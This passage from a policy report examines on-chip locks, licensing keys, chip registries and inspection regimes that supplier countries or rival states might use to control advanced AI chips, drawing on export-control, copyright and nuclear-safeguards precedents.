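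## What would chip-making countries have to agree?

The United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea could together put a control on nearly every advanced AI chip. CNAS says Washington should discuss on-chip controls with the other four governments, because so few places take part in making these chips. The table shows what each government could do.

| Government | What its companies supply | What it could require | What would happen if it withheld supply |
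|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Most AI chip designs, design software, some factory machines | Designers fit the control | Foreign designers and factories lose software, machines and repairs |
| Taiwan | Most manufacturing and packaging of AI chips (TSMC) | Factories refuse designs without the control | Most production of new AI chips stops |
| Netherlands | The only machines that print the finest circuits (ASML) | Buyers of the machines make only AI chips that carry the control | New factories can't open, but existing machines run until they need parts |
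| Japan | Most of the light-sensitive chemicals used in printing circuits | The same condition on chemicals | Factories use up their stocks, probably within months |
| South Korea | Most high-bandwidth memory (SK Hynix and Samsung) | Memory goes only to chips with the control | Many finished chips lack memory, though the American company Micron also makes some |

A country that restricts chipmaking exports can lose leverage if buyers develop alternatives. In 2019, during a political dispute, Japan tightened controls on exports of three chipmaking materials to South Korea. Korean factories kept running, and the Korean government began paying for domestic substitutes.

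The United States could achieve a lot alone, because Nvidia, AMD and Google are American companies and Congress can tell them what to build. But a designer in another country could still have TSMC make chips without the control, and buyers who disliked the American control would have a reason to fund that designer. The United States needs the other four governments mainly to block such orders before a company like this grows large.

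Taiwan's consent matters most because nearly every designer needs TSMC. Huawei allegedly obtained more than 2 million chips from TSMC through front companies, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. If every AI chip had to carry the control, TSMC could inspect designs for it instead of relying only on customers' paperwork. US rules from January 2025 already use a threshold of 30 billion transistors to help decide which chips are presumed to be restricted, and TSMC could use a similar threshold to decide which designs to inspect.

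This check works only for controls built into the circuit, such as Petrie's embedded off-switches. Designers add firmware locks after the factory has made the chip, so the designer's own government would have to enforce those. Someone would also have to certify that the built-in control works, because a front company could submit a design with one that does nothing.

### Every chip, or only exported ones?

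A **default-hardware norm** is a shared rule that every advanced AI chip leaves the factory with the control fitted, whoever buys it. The June version of the Chip Security Act is narrower, exempting chips that stay in the United States. A smuggler could therefore use an American shell company to buy chips without the control and ship them abroad illegally.

Under a default-hardware norm, the smuggler could not buy a new, unlocked chip on the ordinary market. The norm would also make altered chips easier to identify. Suppose customs officers in Singapore open a crate of 100 AI chips and find that they run without a licence. If only exported chips carried locks, the owner could say that these were American chips being sent for legitimate repair. But if locks were standard on all new chips, the officers could use the chips' identity numbers to look up when they were made. Any made after the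 rule began would almost certainly have been altered.

The norm would also keep manufacturers from losing sales because they fitted locks. If Nvidia fitted one and AMD did not, customers who disliked locks would buy from AMD. Making a single version for all markets would also be simpler. CSIS puts the cost of designing a leading AI chip at more than $500 million, so companies have good reason to avoid maintaining separate designs.

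To get companies started before any such agreement exists, CNAS suggests that the US government could promise them access to certain export markets if they build specified security features. For example, it could issue licences more readily for lower-risk customers in China. These promises, which CNAS calls "advance export market commitments", would cost the government little, and Nvidia could weigh the expense of the features against sales it would otherwise lose.

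CNAS also points out that governments need not use the controls as soon as they are built into the chips. Waiting would make the rule easier for allies to accept, but much less effective against smuggling. If American and Japanese chips ran without a licence until further notice, a smuggler could buy them and prevent them from receiving any update that switched the lock on. So the lock would have to be active from the first day, with long or automatic licences for trusted owners.

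### Who would hold the keys?

A flaw in a control can do much more damage if every chip has that control. A flaw in a lock fitted only to exported chips might let smugglers use their chips. If every chip had the same lock and hackers could use the flaw to stop chips, American laboratories, Japanese hospitals and allied armed forces would be exposed at once. The members could reduce this danger by approving several independent designs, though inspectors would then have more designs to check.

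Allies would also depend on whoever signs the licences. CSIS compares this dependence to that of countries buying the F-35, an American fighter jet. Spain, Portugal and Switzerland have cancelled or reconsidered purchases, partly over worries about American control through the aircraft's software. Governments could easily have similar doubts about a lock on all their AI data centres.

The five governments could each hold one signing key, with any three signatures enough to issue a licence. A thief would then need three keys to license a smuggled chip, and three governments would have to refuse together to cut anyone off. If a licence needed all five signatures, any one government could shut down an ally's chips by refusing to sign, and if it needed only one, a thief with one key could license any smuggled chip.

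Under that rule, the United States would need two partners to agree before it could refuse a licence to a suspected smuggler, which American officials might find hard to accept. Malaysia would still have no key. The rule would also have to cover firmware updates.

### Could makers outside the group gain?

CSIS expects companies in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Israel to benefit if buyers come to see American chips as tools of American regulation. It notes that European and Asian firms sold alternatives to the Clipper chip by advertising privacy and independence. This is a serious objection to an American rule, but a much weaker one to a rule that covers factories in Taiwan and South Korea, because a French designer would probably order its chips from TSMC or Samsung and would have to include the same control.

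The exception is a company with its own supply chain, and for now only Huawei has one. Huawei is short of chips for foreign buyers, but that may not last. Ansari warns that the period in which so few companies can make advanced chips is getting shorter, while the controls a treaty would need are still years from being ready.

Heavy conditions might shorten that period further. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, argue that each new layer of monitoring can reduce the time that American firms still have influence over China's AI industry. They describe reports that Beijing was approving some imports of foreign chips only if buyers also bought a minimum share of Chinese ones. A default-hardware norm would give Beijing another reason to require such purchases.

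### Chips already in use

A rule for new chips would not affect existing chips, but their share of the world's computing power would fall quickly. If total computing power doubles every year and every new chip carries the control, then after four years the total will be 2⁴ = 16 times what it was, and the old chips will make up 1 ÷ 16 of it, or about 6%.

Actual growth has been faster. Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that the world's AI computing capacity had grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, doubling roughly every seven months. At that rate, the old chips would make up less than 1% of the total after four years. If investment slowed and capacity grew by only 50% a year, they would still make up 20%.

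| Years after the rule starts | Total grows 1.5-fold a year | Total doubles each year | Total grows 3.3-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 50% | 30% |
| 2 | 44% | 25% | 9% |
| 3 | 30% | 13% | 3% |
| 4 | 20% | 6% | 0.8% |

The table assumes that nobody retires an old chip and, more importantly, that every new chip has the control. Suppose instead that 4% of new computing power comes from chips without it, which is a little above Epoch AI's forecast for Huawei's output in 2026 relative to Nvidia's. If total computing power grows 3.3-fold a year, chips without the control would provide about 4.8% of it after four years, and more than four-fifths of that share would come from new chips. After the first few years, governments would therefore gain more by bringing the remaining chipmakers into the agreement than by hunting for old chips.

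The number of uncontrolled chips can also stay large while their share of the total falls. Epoch AI estimates that 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents were 3% of the world's total, which implies that the world had about 22 million at the end of 2025. None of these chips has a licence lock, and together they are enough for 220 clusters of 100,000 H100s. If their owners keep them running, they will do as much work in 2030 as they do now. CNAS's shortest estimate for developing secure controls is 18 months, and at 3.3-fold annual growth the uncontrolled stock would become six times larger in that time.

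Old chips will also change hands. Tang and Tran note that American data centres are already retiring H200s. Each retired chip could go to a careful research laboratory or to a reseller who supplies smugglers. An agreement could require owners to report every resale and, if the chip supports a firmware lock, to install one before selling. Governments could also buy old chips back, but a million chips at an illustrative $5,000 each would cost $5 billion.

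### Following a chip across borders

To enforce any of this, the members would need a shared list of chips, or **registry**. Ansari's review mentions a proposal by Ramiah and colleagues that combines registries with licences and limits on computing. Suppose the company in Kuala Lumpur orders 500 new chips. A registry could work as follows:

1. The factory in Taiwan records each chip's identity number and public key, and Nvidia adds the buyer's name.
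2. Taiwanese customs compares the export declaration with the registry, and Malaysian customs confirms that 500 chips have arrived.
3. Each chip signs a random number after installation.
4. The company sells 200 chips to a firm in Bangkok. Both companies report the sale, and the registry names the new owner once the chips have answered from Thailand.
5. Sixty of the remaining chips stop answering. Malaysian inspectors visit and ask to see those sixty.
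6. The inspectors find that a broker in Singapore arranged a secret sale, and they send the records to Singapore's prosecutors.

Customs data alone would be less reliable, because a smuggler can describe AI servers as something else. Identity numbers let officials ask about particular chips. Tang and Tran explain that H200s bound for China must first pass through a testing laboratory in the United States, so that Washington can collect a 25% tariff. That laboratory would be a convenient place to record those chips' numbers.

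CSIS points out that large cloud companies rarely run all their chips at once, so the registry would need a category for chips in storage. Owners could abuse that category, and inspectors would have to visit warehouses too. The members would also have to find host countries for the servers that time the replies. CSIS estimates that this would take 100 to 500 servers, at a total cost of $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year.

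A full registry would show where a country keeps its computing power, and its armed forces might want to hide that. Each government could keep its own part of the registry and answer only narrow questions from the others, such as whether a particular chip is still in Malaysia. That would protect secrets, but the others would have to trust the answers unless they could sometimes inspect.

American officials need local consent to search warehouses in transit countries such as Malaysia. CSIS recommends posting more American export officers abroad, and sharing data and running joint investigations with the United Arab Emirates, Malaysia and Hong Kong. The Emirates and Malaysia are realistic partners because both want American chips. Hong Kong is a much less likely partner because it is part of China, and its government says it enforces United Nations sanctions but not those that other countries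 impose on their own.

Countries in the agreement would need matching criminal laws, because a country will usually extradite a suspect only for something that is a crime in both countries. If selling an unlocked chip is illegal in the United States but legal in Thailand, a broker in Bangkok faces little legal risk there. Members could make it a crime to disable the control, to sell tools or services for disabling it, and to knowingly trade in altered chips. Changing a chip's identity number or its registry entry should also be a crime.

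### What happened with copy protection

Governments have agreed on an offence like this before. In 1996, members of the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a United Nations agency, adopted the WIPO Copyright Treaty. Article 11 requires each country to provide "adequate legal protection and effective legal remedies" against people who break the technical locks authors use to protect their work. Article 12 covers people who remove or alter the electronic information that identifies a work, much as a smuggler might alter a chip's identity number. The treaty has more than 110 parties, including the United States and China.

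The treaty left the details to national law. In the United States, the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 banned breaking an access lock and selling tools designed to break one. A wilful first offence for profit can bring five years in prison and a $500,000 fine. The European Union's copyright directive of 2001 required member states to prohibit much the same conduct.

These laws worked best against organised sellers. Team Xecuter, an international group, sold devices that unlocked Nintendo's game consoles. In 2020, police arrested one of its leaders, Gary Bowser, a Canadian living in the Dominican Republic. He was deported to the United States, pleaded guilty, and was sentenced to 40 months in prison. Prosecutors also charged a man in Shenzhen, but he had not been arrested when they announced the case.

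They did far less to stop people from copying a method once it was public. In 1999 a Norwegian teenager, Jon Lech Johansen, helped release DeCSS, a short program that defeated the lock on DVDs. An American court barred a magazine from publishing it, but by then people across the world had copies. Norwegian courts acquitted Johansen in 2003, partly because he had used the program on films he had bought. The program was easy to copy, people used it unseen at home, and countries disagreed about what the offence covered.

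AI chips would be easier to police than pirated films in one respect, because an unlocking program is of little use without a data centre full of chips. Even if the program spread freely, prosecutors could concentrate on brokers and data centres. But the biggest customers for unlocked chips might have a government's protection, which film pirates generally lacked.

A law against defeating the controls on AI chips would need a clear exception for security research. In 2001 a music industry group threatened Edward Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, with legal action under copyright law when he planned to present flaws in its copy protection. He withdrew the paper and presented it months later, after going to court. If a chip law frightened researchers away in the same way, it would leave flaws for smugglers and hostile governments to find.

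### Do any existing groups require on-chip controls?

No group of governments had publicly adopted a requirement for on-chip controls by early December 2026. Three existing arrangements cover parts of what the five would need.

The Wassenaar Arrangement, founded in 1996, is the main international body for coordinating export controls on technology with both civilian and military uses. Its 42 members agree on lists of sensitive goods, and each then decides under its own law what to license. Under its founding document, the *Initial Elements*, members decide by consensus, so Russia, as a member, can block any addition to the lists. Taiwan, which has the most important chip factories, is not a member.

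The Wassenaar Arrangement is also designed to control exports, while a default-hardware norm would govern what companies build. Its members could still help by adding tools for disabling chip controls to its control list. They did something similar in 2013, when they added software for breaking into computers. Security researchers complained that the wording covered their ordinary work, and the members narrowed it in 2017.

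The United States has increasingly worked with smaller groups. In January 2023 it reached an understanding with the Netherlands and Japan on chipmaking machines, but the three governments did not publish a text. That year Japan began to require licences for 23 types of equipment, and the Netherlands did the same for some of ASML's advanced machines. Supplier countries can therefore act together without a treaty. But the understanding restricts who may buy the machines and doesn't specify what their owners must build into chips. In July 2026, Chen and Tozzi (2026) still saw a need for Washington to rally its partners on equipment, in *Creating Effective Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment*.

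The newest group is Pax Silica, which the US State Department launched in December 2025 to build AI supply chains among friendly countries. It began with eleven signatories, according to the Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump's 'Pax Silica' needs to succeed* (2026). The European Union signed in June 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026), and ten more countries joined that week. Nearly three dozen countries also signed a separate statement that favours growth over strict AI regulation, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). A compulsory lock on every advanced chip would be in tension with that statement.

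On 15 November, ten members signed the San Francisco Declaration, which goes further than the founding text. Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026) describes a common framework for identifying sensitive technology, a call for stronger enforcement of national rules, and five proposed working groups, but mentions no controls on the chips themselves. Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) reports that the declaration creates no treaty-like legal duties.

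Pax Silica's closest project to a chip registry is the Silicon Highway, a cargo-screening system that the State Department has proposed, starting in Panama. It would combine cargo manifests, customs declarations and shipping records to find suspicious shipments, and approved shippers would get faster processing. The department offered up to $50 million, but as of 17 November, Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) could not confirm that anyone had received the money or that work had begun. The system might catch a false manifest, but it could not track a chip after delivery.

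Membership has not brought much trust so far. Singapore signed the San Francisco Declaration on a Sunday, and by Monday the US Commerce Department had issued the rule that added Singapore to the list of countries needing chip licences, as Political Wire's *Commerce Moves to Crack Down On Chip Exports* (2026) reports. One of the five proposed working groups would cover technology security and could discuss on-chip controls. That group would need to include Taiwan and the Netherlands, neither of which signed the declaration.

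## What would an agreement between rivals need?

An agreement between rivals would need rules that each side can check on the other's territory, because a chip lock probably cannot hold against the state that owns the chip. Unlike a smuggler, who has to hide from the authorities, a government can take its chips to its own laboratories, have its best engineers work on them for years, and call the work a military secret. It may also control the companies that design and make the chips. The other parties can't count on stopping such an attack, so they need to find out about it soon enough to respond.

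How soon depends on the number of chips. Suppose the agreement bans training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations, and an H100 performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second while training. A thousand secretly unlocked H100s would reach the limit in:

10²⁴ ÷ (1,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 million seconds ≈ 29 days

Ten thousand chips would need about three days, and a hundred would need more than nine months. Monthly inspections could therefore catch a violation using 100 chips in time but not one using 10,000, although 10,000 chips are much harder to hide.

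### How nuclear safeguards work

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has a similar problem, since it cannot stop a government from removing plutonium from its own plants. Its standard agreement with states sets the goal of "timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material". For plutonium, a significant quantity is 8 kg, roughly enough for one bomb. If the plutonium is already separated from spent fuel, the agency tries to detect the diversion within a month.

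The work starts with accounts. Suppose a plant begins the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 120 kg and ships 200 kg. It should have 420 kg left, but inspectors measure 412 kg:

500 + 120 − 200 − 412 = 8 kg unaccounted for

Measurement error or material stuck in pipes could explain some of the gap. The inspectors compare the gap with the error they would expect and investigate if it is too large.

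With seals and cameras, inspectors don't have to measure everything again on each visit. An inspector closes a container with a seal whose unique markings the agency has recorded. Anyone can cut the seal, but replacing it with an identical one is hard. If the seal is intact and the camera shows nothing unusual, inspectors can still rely on the last measurement.

These methods cover only what a state declares. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme, and in 1997 the IAEA adopted a protocol that gives it wider access in states that accept the protocol. The agency has also often learned of violations from national intelligence services, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025).

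Chips are easier to count than plutonium, and each H100 has its own key that can identify it. But chips aren't radioactive, as Ansari points out, so radiation detectors at a border won't find them. More seriously, chips can be used to break the rules without being moved. An intact seal on a plutonium container means the plutonium is almost certainly still inside, but chips in a sealed rack could have spent a whole month on a forbidden training run. Inspectors would have to check what the chips were used for as well as where they are.

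They would also have less time to build the system than the IAEA had. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) notes that the IAEA did not settle its template for inspection agreements until the early 1970s, thirteen years after its founding.

### Which chips and which uses?

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, apply the FlexHEG design, in which a sealed guard processor sits beside each AI chip, to agreements between states. Their proposed agreements would cover data-centre chips above a performance threshold, as US export rules already do. Gaming cards would probably be exempt, because inspectors and intelligence services would soon notice a state or large company building big clusters from them. Aarne and Petrie also propose a census of older chips that lack a guard processor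 and, where possible, a recall to add one.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt work towards AI much smarter than humans, has proposed a stricter plan. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes allowing groups of more than 16 H100s, or their equivalent, only in monitored facilities. At the rate used above, 16 H100s would take about five years to perform 10²⁴ operations.

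Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, require approval and monitoring for those above 10²², and leave smaller ones alone. DeepSeek's R1, at about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, would have exceeded the limit. The limit might have to fall over time. By their figures, the operations needed to reach a given level of ability fall by two-thirds each year, so after three years a developer could match a 10²⁴ run with about 3.7 × 10²². They would therefore also restrict research into better training methods, which is the most intrusive part of their plan.

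Baker and colleagues draw a different conclusion from the same trend. They doubt any agreement could keep a particular level of ability out of reach forever. They would use an agreement to oversee the most advanced systems, so governments could understand new dangers and prepare defences before the technology spread. For example, a party might have to test whether a model could help with weapons of mass destruction before releasing it widely.

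A licence lock that only counts clock cycles could not enforce either kind of rule.

### Who makes the hardware, and who audits it?

Neither China nor the United States would have much reason to trust a guard processor from a company in the other country. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the parties could review an existing design together, or develop a new one and justify every choice to each other. If they couldn't cooperate that closely, each device could contain two guard processors, one from each side, and shut down whenever their outputs differed. A back door in one would be useless without a matching back door in the other. Aarne and Petrie think the duplication might raise the overhead from 5% to 10%.

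Each side could also build the tamper-proof enclosures for the other's chips, since the builder would want them to be hard to open. Swapping guard processors in the same way would be dangerous, because a hidden flaw might let the maker shut down the other side's chips.

For the factories, Aarne and Petrie propose cameras, resident observers from each bloc, random assignment of devices to buyers, and detailed tests on about one device in a thousand. If 1,000 devices were compromised, a sample of that size would have a 63% chance of including at least one:

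1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

Inspectors could sample installed chips at the same rate. Three monthly rounds would raise the chance of detection to 95%, but by then 1,000 unlocked H100s could have finished three forbidden training runs. Sampling on this scale would deter a state that feared discovery but would often be too slow to prevent the first violation.

### Who holds the keys?

If the chips need licences, the parties could share the signing keys, as the five supplier countries might. The choice of rule matters much more when some of the key holders are rivals. Suppose the United States, Japan, France, China and India each hold one key.

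| Rule | Who can authorise use | Who can block it |
|---|---|---|
| Any three of the five | Any three governments, which gives ten possible trios | Any three governments |
| Three, including the United States and China | The United States, China and any one of the others | The United States alone, China alone, or the other three together |
| All five | Only all five together | Any one government |

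Under the first rule, the United States, Japan and France could license their own chips and refuse licences for China's, while China and India together could do neither. China would be very unlikely to accept that, and the United States would object just as strongly to a group in which China had two reliable partners. Each would probably insist on the second rule, which gives both a veto.

Suppose that licences last 90 days, chips stop when they expire, and the two governments fall out the day after a renewal. If each refuses to sign the other's next licences, chips in both countries stop 89 days later, including those that run hospitals and banks. The shared danger might push both sides to settle. But a veto is most useful to a government that has secretly broken the lock on its own chips. If China had done so, it could withhold its signature and stop only everyone else's chips.

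Chips could keep running after signatures lapse, which would prevent this kind of blackmail, but then a party could escape the agreement by waiting for them to lapse.

Aarne and Petrie seek a compromise by enforcing rules through firmware that expires after, say, three months. Every major party must sign new rules, but a smaller number can extend the current ones. If the five governments above were still arguing on day 80, three of them could extend the old rules and keep the chips running. However, a group large enough to sign an extension could publicly agree to stricter rules and secretly extend the old ones for its own chips. Aarne and Petrie suggest using attestation to check which version each chip runs, but a party could claim that the chips with the old version were lost.

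Another proposal is a permanent fallback that would always allow small jobs and models already approved as safe, so hospitals could keep running during a dispute. This fallback would be very hard to build into early versions of the controls.

### What may inspectors open?

Inspectors would have to examine racks without learning the secrets of the models on them. States may find it easier to share the racks' locations. Baker (2023) notes in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that nearly all states agreed to disclose their nuclear energy sites to the IAEA. Belfield would limit visits to the largest clusters, where inspectors could check randomly chosen chips or racks for tampering.

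Baker and colleagues propose examining the work itself in a small computing room that both sides guard. The inspectors supply and secure the chips, and the host controls everything that leaves the room. The host brings in its model and training records, the inspectors run their tests, and only a short result, such as "compliant", comes out.

Military data centres would be the hardest case. If a party could declare a building off limits to inspectors, it could do forbidden training there. The parties might allow a few closed sites and cap the number of chips in each, but inspectors would still have to count the chips going in and out.

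### What counts as tampering, and what follows?

A broken seal or an enclosure that has erased its keys would be clear evidence of tampering. Aarne and Petrie would also make owners explain any period when a chip was switched off, because an owner could have used that time to tamper with it. Failed devices would go to a trusted site for destruction. Baker and colleagues suggest that refusing to cooperate could count as a violation, so inspectors would not have to prove what the party was hiding.

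The agreement would also need a limit on missing chips, preferably set as a number rather than a percentage. A state with a million chips might honestly lose track of 0.2% of them, which is 2,000 chips, about as many as DeepSeek used to train V3. Even an imperfect lock would help here. A party that really had lost the chips would give up nothing by letting the others cancel the chips' licences, so a refusal would be suspicious.

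Baker and colleagues describe a series of responses to ambiguous evidence. The inspectors could ask for an explanation, investigate one site, demand more intrusive checks there, ask for a temporary shutdown of the cluster, or impose a partial penalty. For a serious violation, the other parties could stop complying themselves, impose sanctions, cut off chip supplies or, at the extreme, attack the data centre. The agreement should specify who chooses the response, because a party that expects any broken seal to lead to an attack will probably not allow inspectors to check its seals.

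### What happens if a party leaves?

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a state withdraw with three months' notice, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. A state that left an AI agreement would keep its chips and could start a forbidden training run at once, unless locks on the chips prevented it. The other members could refuse to sell it new chips, but that would take years to have much effect.

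Aarne and Petrie use a simple model to ask when leaving would pay. Staying in the agreement is worth 1. A state that defects first starts a race, which ends in catastrophe with probability *d*. If there is no catastrophe, the defector wins with probability *p*, and winning is worth *W*. Catastrophe and defeat are both worth 0. Staying is the better choice if:

*W* × (1 − *d*) × *p* < 1

With *W* at 1.5 and *d* at 10%, a state should stay in the agreement unless defecting first gives it at least a 74% chance of winning. This threshold depends heavily on the assumptions. If winning is worth 2, it drops to 56%. In the model, losing a race is no better than catastrophe. If losing is instead worth 0.5, with *W* still at 1.5, the threshold is 61%.

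In the model, locks also carry a risk. If the agreement relies only on verification, a side that detects a violation can respond immediately, because its own chips have no restrictions. If every chip has a lock and one side secretly learns to break it, the other side's chips stay locked while it tries to catch up, which could be worse than having no locks. Aarne and Petrie therefore think an agreement based on verification would probably be more stable, provided it dealt with the dangers that led the parties to sign it.

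### How far do the main proposals rely on the chip?

| Proposal | Main parties | Role of controls in or beside the chip | What it uses if they fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aarne and Petrie | Ideally every state that can make AI chips | Central: a guard processor with each data-centre AI chip | Factory oversight, a registry, inspections, intelligence and retaliation |
| Belfield | The United States and its chip-making allies, with a way in for others | Third of four phases | A registry, random audits and refusal to supply new chips |
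| Baker and colleagues | Rival states in general | One of six separate layers | Outside sensors, whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence |
| Scher and colleagues | The United States and China first, then all states | A later improvement | Inspectors at the chips, intelligence, sanctions and, if necessary, disruption |

None of the four relies on hardware controls alone. Even Aarne and Petrie, who rely on them most, expect inspectors to look for tampering, at least at first. They write that a registry would be unnecessary only if the devices were perfectly tamper-proof, could block every violation themselves, and faced no competition from unprotected chips.

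Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement is mainly an agreement among suppliers to sell large quantities of advanced chips only to countries whose AI regulation meets standards set by an international agency. The first step, a registry, would need reports from as few as six companies. Belfield thinks the agency is more likely to exclude China than include it, so the proposal is more an offer to rivals than an agreement between them. The threat to withhold chips would work better on Malaysia than on China, which can buy from Huawei and smugglers.

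Scher and colleagues want inspectors to have continuing physical access to the chips from the start. They would later use tamper-resistant controls on the chips to reduce the number of inspections and allow more kinds of work. They don't trust remote checks on chips whose location is unknown, partly because an owner could refuse to update the firmware.

Baker and colleagues give the fullest account of what to do without trustworthy chips. On-chip checks could offer the clearest view of the work, but today's chips probably have flaws that nobody can repair after manufacture. Replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. They would therefore put separate devices around the chips, which the parties could design for security and add to existing data centres:

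1. The developer declares which training runs it carried out and hands over its records through a system that keeps them confidential.
2. Trusted computers repeat randomly chosen parts of a run to check that they give roughly the same results.
3. Taps on the network record a random sample of the data passing between servers, and inspectors compare it with the declared work.
4. Power meters and other sensors show roughly how much computing took place. If they indicate 1,000 chip-days of work and the declared runs explain only 800, the developer has to account for the rest.

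These devices also have weaknesses. The best taps would require changes to the equipment that links the chips. Estimates from power use are imprecise, so a developer might hide a small run within the margin of error.

The remaining three layers depend on people. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors, and Google's on Gemini lists 1,254. Anyone on a project that size might report a violation or reveal it in an interview. These methods need no new technology, so governments could start using them quickly. But a state could limit a secret project to a few loyal people, and such projects will need fewer people as AI does more of the research.

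Baker and colleagues' approach seems the most robust of the four, because a flaw in one kind of chip would not end the agreement. It is also the most complicated, and its technical layers still need a lot of research.

### The readiness gap

Ansari finds that many of the tools an agreement most needs are the least developed. The on-chip meters, off-switches and FlexHEG devices that he classes as still needing research would all suit a treaty well. Proof of training (records that let an inspector confirm how a developer produced a model) would too, and it is no further along. A system for several governments to jointly control training runs is even less developed, because nobody has built a prototype.

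Ansari also rates inspections, electricity monitoring and chip registries as good fits for a treaty, and these simpler tools are ready or nearly so. Parties to an early agreement could therefore count chips and look for large undeclared sites, but they would have trouble proving what a declared site had computed.

Developing the controls would take 18 months to four years, and the new chips would take four more years to spread. If work started at the beginning of 2027, the controls would be in wide use between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Ansari thinks the supplier countries could lose the power to impose such controls by about 2032 in a pessimistic case or 2036 in an optimistic one. The slowest schedule would finish more than two years after the first date and about one year before the second. Both dates are rough guesses, but they leave little room for delay.

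### The sovereignty objection

Many governments would refuse to let foreigners decide whether their computers run. Ansari considers this a political problem that engineering alone cannot solve. He notes that even the IAEA, the usual model for such an agreement, works with the consent of its members and cannot switch off a reactor. Belfield also expects critics to call the agreement unfair, as they do the Non-Proliferation Treaty, for dividing the world into states that may have a dangerous technology and states that may not.

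Supporters can argue that if governments share the keys, no single one has to hold the power, but sharing helps only the governments that get a key. Aarne and Petrie suggest that smaller states could hold a key as a group, which would give Malaysia a small voice but not a veto.

A better reply is to give up the off-switch. In an agreement based on verification, a state can refuse to answer a question and accept the consequences, as it can with the IAEA. Baker and colleagues describe a compromise that keeps licences but removes the foreign veto. The host country's chips would approve each licence, and inspectors would monitor every message to and from those chips, so the inspectors would know which chips had licences but could not refuse a licence.

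Belfield also argues that critics should compare the agreement with current policy. The US already uses export controls to decide which countries get advanced chips, and under an agreement a country would at least know what it had to do to receive them. This is a fair point for countries that want American chips and can't get enough, but it is less persuasive for a government that expects to make its own.

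The objection is therefore very strong against remote locks and much weaker against inspections. Locks are also the less mature technology and could make an agreement less stable, so rivals have reason to begin with inspections.

### Where does diplomacy stand?

As of early December 2026, no public agreement between the United States and China limits the use of AI chips or lets either country inspect the other's data centres. Both countries signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks in 2023. Their officials met in Geneva in May 2024 for the two governments' first talks on AI, and that November Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. None of these steps created a way to check compliance.

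The US and Chinese governments are still arguing over sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips and alleged back doors in its H20 chips, which makes it harder for them to design security hardware together.

Some pressure for cooperation now comes from inside the industry. In an open letter of 28 July 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the research. The letter does not bind any government, but work on such tools could start before a treaty exists. Baker and colleagues suggest research funding, voluntary trials at companies and test attacks by independent teams as first steps. Scher and colleagues would start with measures to build confidence and make AI development more transparent, then add binding limits.
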